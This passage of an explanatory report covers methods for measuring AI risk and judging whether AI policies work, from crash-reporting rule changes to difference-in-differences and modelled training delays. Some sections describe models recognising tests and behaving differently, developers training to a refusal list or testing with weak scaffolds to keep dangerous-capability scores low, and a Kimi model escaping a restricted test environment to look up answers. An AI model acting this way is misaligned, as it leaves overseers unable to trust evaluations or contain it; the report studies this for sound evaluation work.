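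Countries can also pool their figures. A country with 25 incidents a year can detect a fall only if it is at least 64%, but ten such countries together can detect a fall of about 23% if they all adopt the policy and count incidents in the same way. The nuclear programme pooled data from all American plants from the start. The South Texas plant had one precursor in the programme's history before 2024 and three in that year, far too few to show a trend. But pooled figures show only the average effect, so a policy that works in two countries out of ten may go unnoticed.

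Pooling different outcomes can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two kinds of behaviour, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, but the overall score for seven kinds did not change. Pooling the same outcome across many places is safer.

Naming the outcome in advance takes almost no effort and reduces the risk of false alarms from testing many outcomes. The NRC tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found one significant result, a decrease at boiling-water reactors. If the nine tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 37%. *evalci* (2026), a software tool for comparing AI models, corrects for this across every comparison, so users cannot select only the best-looking ones. It can also calculate how many questions a test needs for 80% power.

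Naming the date in advance also makes a change easier to detect. If large wars had continued at their pre-1940 rate, the next 64 years would have had about ten on average, with only about a 6% chance of five or fewer. Clauset's figure of 62% is much higher largely because a peaceful stretch could begin in any year. Someone who had predicted in 1940 that large wars would become rarer would have had much stronger evidence than someone who noticed the pattern afterwards.

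Correcting for testing many outcomes also reduces power. A simple correction for ten outcomes divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the smallest detectable change in each by about 30%. A government avoids this loss if it names one main outcome before its law takes effect, and it can still report the other nine as possible effects to study later.

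## When a policy or a measured party changes the measurement

A statistical test can show that a figure changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the risk itself changed or only the way it was measured. A policy can affect the measurement by changing what people have to report. Companies can affect it too, because they write many of the records and train the models that testers assess.

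Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms a year in a country and the official count captures 5% of them, or 50. A new law makes companies take precautions and report incidents. Harms fall to 800, but the share reported rises to 20%, so the count more than triples to 160. The law worked, but the published count suggests that harm rose sharply. If a later government narrows the reporting duty and the share drops to 10%, the count will halve to 80 with no change in harm.

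The reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will probably raise counts in this way. Santoro, writing in April 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of the EU duty. Any database that adds these reports to its older sources should mark the date as a series break.

### The US crash reporting order

Car crash reporting is a well-documented example. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or "Level 2" driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

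NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) covered every crash on a public road with an automated driving system in use, however small the damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it on 16 June 2025 with narrower rules. This table shows which crashes companies had to report before and after that date:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving, before | Automated driving, after | Driver assistance, before | Driver assistance, after |
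|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or airbag deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tow-away only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | If involved | If struck | If involved | If struck |
| Damage only, above $1,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Damage only, $1,000 or less | Yes | Only if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle | No | No |

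Under the old rules, a cyclist could count as involved without being hit, for example by allegedly causing a driver to swerve into another car.

The amendment also cut duplicate reports. Every company connected with a crash used to have to report it, but now one report is usually enough. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents, partly because several companies reported the same crash and partly because companies filed updates. The number of records would therefore fall after the amendment even if the number of reportable crashes stayed the same.

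Teoh and colleagues were left with 736 crashes after removing events that were not crashes, happened off public roads or did not involve the automation. They judged 78% of these too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the new reporting rules covered only the other 22%, the count would drop from 736 to about 162 with no change in safety. The real drop is surely smaller, because the new rules still cover some minor crashes and because a light bump can damage these cars' expensive sensors. But the rules now leave out a typical kind of crash, in which another driver gently bumps the automated car.

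For driver assistance, the main change was to the reporting of crashes in which a car needed towing. NHTSA said that crashes that qualified only because a driver-assistance car needed towing made up 8% of all reports under the old criteria, according to an Associated Press report published by Carrier Management (2025). That share is uncertain because the column for tow-aways was mostly blank. Teslas accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 driver-assistance crashes reported in the previous 12 months. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had complained that the old rules made the company look bad. NHTSA denied that the new rules favoured one type of system.

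A change that happened on one day can look like a long trend in yearly figures. Suppose companies filed 100 reports a month under the old rules, and new rules that took effect in mid-June 2025 required only 60 of them. The totals would be 1,200 for 2024, 940 for 2025 and 720 for 2026. A reader would see two successive falls of more than 20%, which look more like steady progress than the effect of a rule change.

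Exposure was also changing quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which compares automated-vehicle incidents in 2024 and 2025, cites industry estimates that autonomous vehicles in the United States had driven a total of 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. They therefore drove about 26 million miles in the first period and 75 million in the second. At a constant crash rate, reports should have nearly tripled, so even a flat count could hide a large change in either safety or reporting.

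### Joining the two versions

NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, has separate files for crashes reported before and after the amendment, which makes the break easy to see. The page's charts used to sort crashes by the system a car was equipped with and now sort them by the system in use, which can move a crash from one chart to the other.

Every crash reportable under the new rules was also reportable under the old ones, so analysts could in principle get a continuous series by applying the new rules to the old reports. This works for deaths and airbags, but not for the $1,000 damage threshold, because the old reports often describe damage only vaguely, as in "sustained minor damage".

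Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined both sets of files to compare the kinds of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. Jang removed duplicates and irrelevant events, which reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents from 2021 to August 2026, and then applied a severity floor, keeping only crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow-away. Both versions of the order cover nearly all such crashes, so a yearly series could use the same floor.

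Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. If an operator learned to restart such cars at the roadside, tow-aways would fall even though crashes were no less serious.

Counting a tow-away only when the other vehicle needed towing cuts the number of crashes above the floor from 1,052 to 384. This makes the series more comparable but less sensitive. Of the 384 crashes, 119 happened by the end of 2024, or about 34 a year, and at that rate a fall would be detectable only if it reached about 56%. The rate has since grown to about 160 a year, which lowers the threshold to about 29%.

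### Records that companies write themselves

A company can have more reported crashes because it knows about more of them. NHTSA warns that manufacturers whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than those that rely on customer reports. A manufacturer could therefore lower its count by collecting less data.

Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to infer from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators word their accounts. A company that changed its wording could shift a data series based on these descriptions, particularly now that language models are used more to read them.

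Figures that companies publish voluntarily are even easier to change. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla stopped publishing its Autopilot safety data for more than a year and edited earlier figures when it resumed.

The crash order is still useful. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which looks for incidents that need attention, from evaluation, which compares systems. NHTSA set up the order to find safety defects, and one detailed report can be enough for that. Judging whether cars have become safer requires consistent reporting and mileage data, and companies do not have to disclose their mileage.

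### Tests that become targets

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that people are rewarded or punished for.

Suppose a law requires AI models to refuse at least 95% of a published list of harmful requests. Until then, the refusal rate on the list was a good guide to how models handled harmful requests in general. Developers can now pass by training their models on the list:

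| Share of harmful requests refused | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on the published list | 80% | 98% |
| New requests of the same kind | 80% | 85% |

Refusals of new requests rose by five points, so the law did some good. The other 13 points of the published improvement came from training for the test. A series that included only the listed requests would greatly exaggerate the law's effect.

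Some company policies create the opposite incentive, because they require stricter safeguards once a model passes a threshold on a test of dangerous skills. A low score benefits a developer that wants to avoid the cost of those safeguards. The developer could leave hacking material out of the training data, which would make the model less dangerous, or test the model with a weak scaffold, which would leave it just as dangerous. The yearly scores would fall in both cases, but an outside tester with a good scaffold could tell the difference.

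Companies could also try to stay under the crash order's $1,000 damage threshold for reporting. They judge for themselves whether damage is likely to exceed it, so lower estimates would mean fewer reports.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently during a test without its developer intending it to. Apollo Research's tests of a Claude 4.6 model have shown how this can make a safety assessment unreliable.

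*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models studied, given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the models represent a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. The classifier may also be picking up partly on differences in style.

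Recognition can bias results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models detect tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The effect on a measured rate of harmful behaviour is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when unaware + r × rate when aware

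Here r is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests. Suppose a model behaves harmfully 10% of the time when unaware that it is being tested and 2% when aware. If r rises from 20% to 60% between two yearly editions, the measured rate falls by 38%, from 8.4% to 5.2%, although users are no safer. If the model instead behaved harmfully 14% of the time when aware, the same rise in r would increase the measured rate from 10.8% to 12.4%.

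The bias is large only if awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But models may recognise tests without saying so. Another 2026 study that Kaplan cites, by Nayan and colleagues, found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on it vary independently. A result for one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

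Testers should publish an estimate of r with every safety score, along with the scores for recognised and unrecognised tests. This would show whether an improvement coincided with a jump in recognition. It would not remove the bias completely, because the most extreme scenarios are probably also the easiest to recognise.

### More disclosure, little detail

Company disclosures can grow rapidly while adding little information. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. Software extracted 24,189 passages by searching for AI-related terms. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the passages by type, such as use of AI or risk from AI, and rated how substantive they were. A general remark that AI may affect the business counted as boilerplate. To count as substantive, a risk passage had to describe a specific mechanism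 and give details such as concrete controls or measurable targets.

| Share of annual reports | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI use by the company | 13.8% | 45.2% |
| Mention AI risk | 2.8% | 41.2% |

In 2025, 4.3% of reports had substantive disclosure of AI risk, which is about one in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk. This figure may be a little low, because the researchers gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones would not count as substantive.

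The share mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% to 30.4% between 2023 and 2024, which is too large a rise to be a classification error. When Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages labelled by a person, it found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of those it labelled as risk were correct. But the series measures what companies choose to write about, so the rise doesn't show that the risk itself tripled.

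American companies show a similar pattern. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share that mentioned AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the disclosures were generic. US regulators had repeatedly warned companies to describe these risks more accurately.

If a law required every annual report to discuss AI risk, the share of reports that mention it would jump to nearly 100% and stop being informative. The share with substantive disclosure would stay informative longer, but companies could use AI to write specific-sounding text that meets the criteria, so researchers would eventually have to check whether the controls described exist.

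### Protecting a series

Secret test questions are harder to train for. Testers could also replace a quarter of them each year, so that each edition shares three-quarters of its questions with the one before and no question stays in use for more than four years. With 200 questions, only 150 could then be compared directly from one year to the next, which would raise the smallest detectable difference from about nine percentage points to about ten.

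Keeping test questions secret also has more serious drawbacks. Outsiders cannot find faulty questions until the testers retire the questions and publish them, and developers cannot easily challenge a bad result. Testers who send questions to a model on its developer's servers have to trust the developer not to keep them. Secrecy also does not stop a test from becoming saturated.

Outside testers have less reason to want a particular score, but they need money and access to the models. Some ways of dealing with models that recognise tests require more than ordinary access. For example, in a 2025 study that Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers may also decline to give a result they do not trust, as Apollo did. That is honest, but it leaves a gap in the series, probably for the models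 that are best at recognising tests.

A second data source that the policy does not affect can show whether a change is real. If reports under the crash order fell by 40% in the month of the amendment while police records of the same vehicles' crashes stayed level, the new rules probably caused the drop. Police data are also incomplete, however. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of injury crashes, were not reported to the police. Police report formats also differ from state to state, and insurance claims, another possible source, are harder for researchers to obtain.

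The second source must also capture harm. Annual reports would be a poor choice for AI incidents, because Jaworski and Sutton found only seven in their whole collection that disclosed harm from AI.

The most direct remedy is parallel reporting, in which companies report under both the old and new rules for a while before the new one takes over. The overlap shows how much of the change in reported crashes comes from the rule. This takes little extra work when the new rule is narrower, because companies already report everything it covers and would only have to tick a box to show whether each crash would still be reportable.

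NHTSA issued its amendment on 24 April 2025, 53 days before it took effect. At the previous year's pace, it would have received about 150 reports on driver assistance in that time. If about 90% of those reports would still have been required under the new rules, the sample would have been enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

Parallel reporting takes more work when a new rule is broader, because companies have to collect extra reports before the law requires them. They may also report less carefully during a trial period without penalties, which would make the overlap misleading. A government that doesn't want to wait can instead run the old rule alongside the new one for a few months after the change. The current crash order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued, so NHTSA will have another chance to plan an overlap if it changes the rules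 again.

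## Separating a policy's effect from other causes

Even an undistorted figure can change for reasons that have nothing to do with a policy. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

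| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The measure lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points compared with the version trained without the cuts, which shows what would have happened otherwise. The score still rose by about 48 points between the two released models, but without the measure it would have risen by about 57. Comparing only the released models therefore makes the measure look like a failure.

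The main rival cause in this case is extra post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on this stage. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown along with the extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages and kept the general coding tasks. In the test, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

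The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, though the effect looks small in percentage points because the scores are close to the maximum. Some of the increase could be chance, since training the same model twice can give slightly different results, and nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the test.

The effect on attackers was probably smaller than the effect on the model. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If no open model scored higher, releasing K3.1 Pro without the cuts would have raised the best freely available score by 4.8 points. The cuts prevented that rise, but an attacker could still download DeepSeek's model.

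Few evaluators have a second version of what they are studying to compare it with. Someone without Moonshot's internal score might have used DeepSeek's model as the comparison and concluded that the cuts lowered the score by 4.7 points. That estimate would have had the right direction and half the true size, but only by luck, because the two models differ in much more than their hacking data.

### From a rule to a reduction in harm

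Moonshot's comparison covers one link in a longer chain. A law reduces risk only if companies comply, their compliance changes how AI systems behave or how people use them, and that change prevents harm. Suppose a law requires developers to remove hacking material from training data. Developers of 80% of the models that attackers use comply, attacks using those models succeed 10% less often, and half of the attackers who used them switch to models with no such limits. The number of successful attacks then falls by only 4%:

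0.8 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.04

Measuring only compliance would give 80%, and measuring only the effect on the models would give 10%. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure the law's effect on harm.

Some evaluations stop at the text of the policy, before the first link. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose scoring countries' AI policies from 1 to 5 on 25 criteria. The "Effectiveness and Feasibility" category covers matters such as clear duties, penalties, funding and capable institutions, rather than results, and they warn that a good score is not evidence that the policy caused an outcome. On legal force, for example, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. Singapore's guidance could still change more behaviour if companies follow it and the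 other two governments enforce their laws weakly.

Prabhakar and colleagues leave testing outcomes to later studies, which would need several years of data and a causal design. Their framework can help those studies identify which rules were in force at the time of a risk measurement, because each assessment lists every policy in place on a stated date and a change in the law creates a new version.

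Other evaluations each test one link in the chain from policy to reduced harm. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in writing. Moonshot measured how a change in training affected a test score. Studies of Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 examined whether people got around it and how it affected their work. The link governments care about most, from changed behaviour to reduced harm, seems to have been studied least.

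### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a policy with an extension of the trend before it. The design assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. In this invented example, a law takes effect after the fourth quarter:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms recorded | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 50 | 53 |
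| Earlier trend extended | – | – | – | – | 56 | 60 |

The average rises from 46 harms a quarter before the law to 51.5 after it. But the earlier trend would have led to 56 and then 60, so the estimated effect is a fall of 6 harms in the fifth quarter and 7 in the sixth, or 11–12%. Analysts usually fit all the quarters at once with an equation such as

harms = a + b × t + c × P + d × P × (t − 5)

where t is the quarter and P is 0 before the law and 1 after it. Here c is the immediate change (−6) and d is the change in the slope (−1 a quarter).

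The estimated effect of a policy depends heavily on the shape of the trend assumed to continue without it. This is a serious problem for AI because so many quantities grow quickly. Suppose a count goes from 40 to 60 to 90 in three years, a law takes effect, and the next count is 120. Three earlier counts are too few to establish which trend is right. A straight line fitted to them predicts about 113, so the law seems to have raised the count by 6%. Constant growth of 50% a year predicts 135, so the law seems to have cut it by 11%.

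The design also needs a start date for the policy. South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, but the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. A later regulation revised the dates for several duties on high-risk systems.

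Companies can act before a law applies, so comparing the years just before and after it takes effect can understate what it achieved. If there would have been 100 harms a year without the law, but companies' preparations cut this to 80 in the year before it takes effect and there are 70 in the year after, the law has reduced annual harms by 30%. Comparing those two years shows a reduction of only 12.5%. Counting from the day the law passed solves this only if companies didn't start preparing earlier, such as when they first saw a draft. Companies may also rush out products before the rules apply, which makes the last year before the law look worse and exaggerates the law's effect.

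### Comparing with places the policy does not cover

A difference in differences uses a second group, which the policy does not cover, to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = change in the covered group − change in the comparison group

Italy's ban on ChatGPT suits this design unusually well. The country's data protection authority blocked the service with little warning at the start of April 2023, and the ban lasted four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, the share of programmers affiliated with an organisation who published a software release on a given day fell by 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the other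 two countries. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of 1.2 points, about half the average share of 2.4%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. It was also the only significant result among eight for those two days, when four measures of output were each tested separately for programmers with and without an affiliation. If the eight tests had been independent and the ban had had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would have been about 34%. Releases were the economists' preferred measure, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. They found no significant effect in the next three working days.

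Later studies of the same ban reached different conclusions:

| Study | Comparison group | Period studied after the ban began | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Austria and France | Two working days, then three more | Releases down about 50%, then no significant effect |
| *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) | Other European programmers | Four working days | No significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output |
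| Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code* | France and Portugal | The four-week ban and four weeks after it | Productivity down 6.4%, learning of new programming languages down 8.4% |

The 2024 study found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity had gained the most from it. They argue that four days is too short a window, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is reasonable, but a longer window also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. Their study includes 88,022 programmers, which greatly reduces the noise from individuals, but only one country had a ban. A strike or holiday that affected only Italy would look like an effect of the ban however many Italians the study included.

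The studies also disagree about evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and suggest that output fell because people spent time setting these up. If so, the 50% fall reflects the effort of evading the ban and is weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their own checks that evasion probably had little effect on their results. If a quarter of programmers had kept their access, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 8.5% for those who lost it.

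All of these results concern programmers' work. The regulator imposed the ban to protect personal data. A study of programmers' output can show any harm the ban did to their work, but not whether it made anyone's data safer.

The design's key assumption is that trends are parallel. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), which used the design to study bans on individual influencers, states this as the assumption that the gap between the two groups would have stayed constant without the bans. But a gap can be constant in absolute numbers or in percentages. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 130 in a country with a new AI law and from 60 to 90 in a country without one. Both counts rise by 30, so the law seems to have done nothing. But the second country's count rose by 50%, and the same percentage rise would have taken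 the first country to 150, so the law seems to have cut incidents by 13%. The influencer study analysed logarithms, which compares percentage changes. That is probably the better choice for AI too, since its use grows at very different rates from very different starting points.

Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy. Bonabi and colleagues had eight weeks of data from before the ban. An annual series with two editions before a law gives only one earlier change to compare, so the check is very weak.

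Models sold worldwide create a bigger problem, because a law in one country can change what people use everywhere. Suppose two countries each have 100 harms a year and one passes a law requiring better safeguards. If developers add the safeguards to the product they sell in both, and harms fall to 80 a year in each, comparing the two countries gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the law prevented 40 harms a year.

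Spillovers can also make a useless law look effective. If scammers respond to a law by moving ten frauds to the comparison country, harms fall from 100 to 90 in the country with the law and rise from 100 to 110 in the other. The estimated effect is a fall of 20, although the total has not changed. Adding together the harms in both countries would reveal this, but would leave no comparison group.

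Companies can avoid some of these problems when they test their own products. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) describes a new recommendation system that launched in Japan's Kanto region but not in the Kansai-Tokai area. Few users would travel between the two areas because they are so far apart, and users could not prepare for the launch because it was not announced. An AI law is harder to test this way because governments cannot pass laws in secret and AI models cross borders much more easily than people do.

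### Building a comparison from several places

If no single country resembles the one with the policy, analysts can combine several. This method, called synthetic control, looks for a weighted average of other places that matches the covered place before the policy, and then follows that average afterwards. In this invented example, an equal mix of two countries gives a perfect match:

| Harms recorded | Country with a law | Country A | Country B | Average of A and B |
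|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the law | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| One year before | 80 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| One year after | 85 | 70 | 130 | 100 |

The law seems to have prevented 15 of 100 harms. Neither country alone would have been a good comparison, since one started lower and the other higher. The method assumes that a mix that reproduces the past would also have reproduced what happened next without the law. Two earlier years are weak evidence for this assumption, because many mixes will match two numbers by chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the method to estimate the rise in evasion after Italy's ban, and they had daily figures on web searches and on users of the anonymity software Tor.

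To judge whether a result could be due to chance, analysts can repeat the calculation for every other place as if it had the policy. If the place that did have the policy shows the largest effect of 25, chance alone would put it first one time in 25, or 4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky had data for 25 EU countries, which is just enough to meet the usual 5% standard. With the eight jurisdictions that Prabhakar and colleagues compare, that probability can't fall below one in eight, or 12.5%, however large the effect.

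The same limit applies to studies of companies, because only a handful of developers make the most capable models. The leader is especially hard to match, since no average of weaker competitors can reproduce its scores. California is hard to match among American states for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is home to many of the leading AI companies, so a mix of Ohio, Texas and Florida would be a poor guide to what California's developers would have done without SB 53.

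### Comparing models on either side of a threshold

Some laws apply only above a numerical threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, defines "high-performance AI" partly by whether training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above such a threshold with cases just below it. The design assumes the two groups would have been alike without the rule, since a model trained with slightly more computing power should not be much more dangerous.

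Suppose a rule applies only to models above a certain size. If models just below the limit cause 6 harms per million uses and those just above it cause 4.5, the rule seems to have cut harm by 25%. Comparing the averages for all large and all small models, say 9 and 3 harms per million uses, would instead suggest that the rule tripled harm.

The estimate needs adjusting if the rule doesn't cover every model above the limit. Korea's definition has other conditions besides computing power. If only half of the models just above the limit met all of these conditions, and the others caused the same 6 harms as models below it, the average drop of 1.5 would come entirely from the covered half. The drop for those models would be 3, or 50%.

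However, developers choose how much computing power to use, which undermines the comparison. A developer that planned to exceed the limit by 5% can shorten the training slightly and avoid the rule. If developers who dislike safety rules do this and careful ones do not, models just below the limit will be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the rule's effect. Analysts can check whether models cluster just below the limit. Twelve models just below it and three just above would be a warning sign, although with so few models the pattern could be partly chance.

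Few models are likely to be near any one limit, so a study may also have to include models trained with half or twice as much computing power. Those models are less alike, which weakens the main assumption. The result also applies only near the limit. A rule that works well for models trained with about 10²⁶ operations may do nothing for models trained with a hundred times as many, which are the ones lawmakers are likely to worry about.

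### Several policies at once, and policies that follow danger

Governments often introduce AI policies around the same time. In January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act and AI amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect, and Singapore issued a framework for AI agents. A study that used China or Singapore as the comparison for South Korea would measure the difference between two policies' effects. A developer active in all three countries might have changed its practices that month because of any of the three policies.

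Evaluators can sometimes separate the effects of overlapping policies by measuring an outcome that only one of them should affect. China has required labels on certain AI-generated content since September 2025. That rule might reduce the number of people deceived by fake videos, but it should not affect crashes of self-driving cars. If recorded deceptions fell by 30% and recorded crashes by 25%, a shared cause, such as less press coverage of AI, would probably explain both drops. This check fails when two policies target the same harm, as several rules on the most capable models do.

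Governments and companies also tend to act when they see danger rising. Moonshot announced its cuts as fears grew that AI could make hacking much easier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). K3 had also escaped from a restricted test environment in August to look up a test's answers online. If developers remove hacking data only once their models are good at hacking, the models with the strictest data policies will also be the best at hacking. An analyst who compared them with models under looser policies, without accounting for this difference, would conclude that the strict policies made models more dangerous.

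The opposite error can occur when a government reacts to one bad year. Suppose a country averages 100 incidents a year with no trend, has 130 in one year by bad luck, and passes a law in response. The next year will probably have about 100 incidents again, a fall of 23%, even if the law does nothing. Data from several earlier years would help show whether the bad year was part of a trend. It would also help to know why the government acted when it did, which incident statistics cannot show.

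### Modelled effects

When no comparison is available, researchers can simulate the future with and without a policy. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), for example, reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training (pretraining) of its next model until at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks and notes that no particular incident prompted it. Only one company paused, and it announced other measures on the same day, so it is hard to isolate the delay's effect using comparison groups.

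The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. An important reason the effect is small is that research continues during the delay, so the company can still develop better methods and use them when training resumes.

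Lifland also gives estimates for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the longer one for legislation. A model can estimate the effects of the training delay and the waiting period separately, which before-and-after figures could not do because Anthropic introduced the two together.

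Such an estimate is the difference between two imagined histories, so it depends entirely on the modellers' assumptions. They have to assume how much progress depends on large training runs rather than on research, how much AI will speed up that research, what counts as a dangerous capability, and how companies will apply the policy. The figures for 14 days are for a company that keeps to the waiting period throughout the time when AI is taking over AI research. Those for 60–90 days are for a company that starts in January 2027 and applies the waiting period to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Both sets of figures are medians of wide distributions.

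The ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the individual estimates. An error about how fast AI will speed up research would affect all the estimates, so the long waiting period would probably still come out well ahead of the training delay. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and a small estimate for Anthropic's milder measure fits that view. That is a good reason for others to run the model with their own assumptions.

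No annual series could confirm a delay of 2 to 3 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a delay of two and a half days lowers them by about 1.6% on any given date, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Even if analysts knew the trend perfectly and each measurement were typically off by only 20%, they would need about 2,500 independent measurements before the delay and as many after it to detect it. A two-month delay would lower horizons by about 32%, which is large enough to look for, but only if analysts knew how fast AI would otherwise have advanced.

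More data would not solve the problem, because the modelled outcome is the date of an event that happens only once. If an AI system first reaches some dangerous capability on 10 March 2028, nobody will be able to observe whether it would have done so on 7 March without the policy. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind the estimate, for example by measuring how much faster people do AI research with a new AI model than with an old one. An estimate based on tested assumptions deserves more trust, but it is still a forecast of the policy's effect rather than a measurement.

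### Introducing rules in stages or by lot

Governments could make their policies easier to evaluate by phasing them in. Suppose a regulator wants to audit 1,000 employers that use AI to choose job candidates but has staff for only 500 audits a year. It could choose at random which employers to audit first. If after a year there are 8 upheld complaints of discrimination per 1,000 applicants at the audited employers and 10 at the others, the audits probably prevented about a fifth of the complaints at the employers they covered. Random selection ensures that the regulator does not pick the worst employers first, and since it could not have audited everyone in the first year, the evaluation leaves nobody worse protected.

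Employers waiting for their audit might improve their practices early, which would make the audits look less effective than they are. Keeping the order of the audits secret would not help, because every employer would still know that an audit was coming within two years. The regulator could still learn whether being audited has any effect beyond that of expecting an audit.

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, but these mostly separate different types of duty. Each duty starts on the same day for most of the companies it covers, which leaves few companies for comparison. Starting the same duty at different times for different companies would create a comparison group. Companies that had to comply first would complain of unfair competition, with some justification, so the gap would have to be short or the early group would need compensation.

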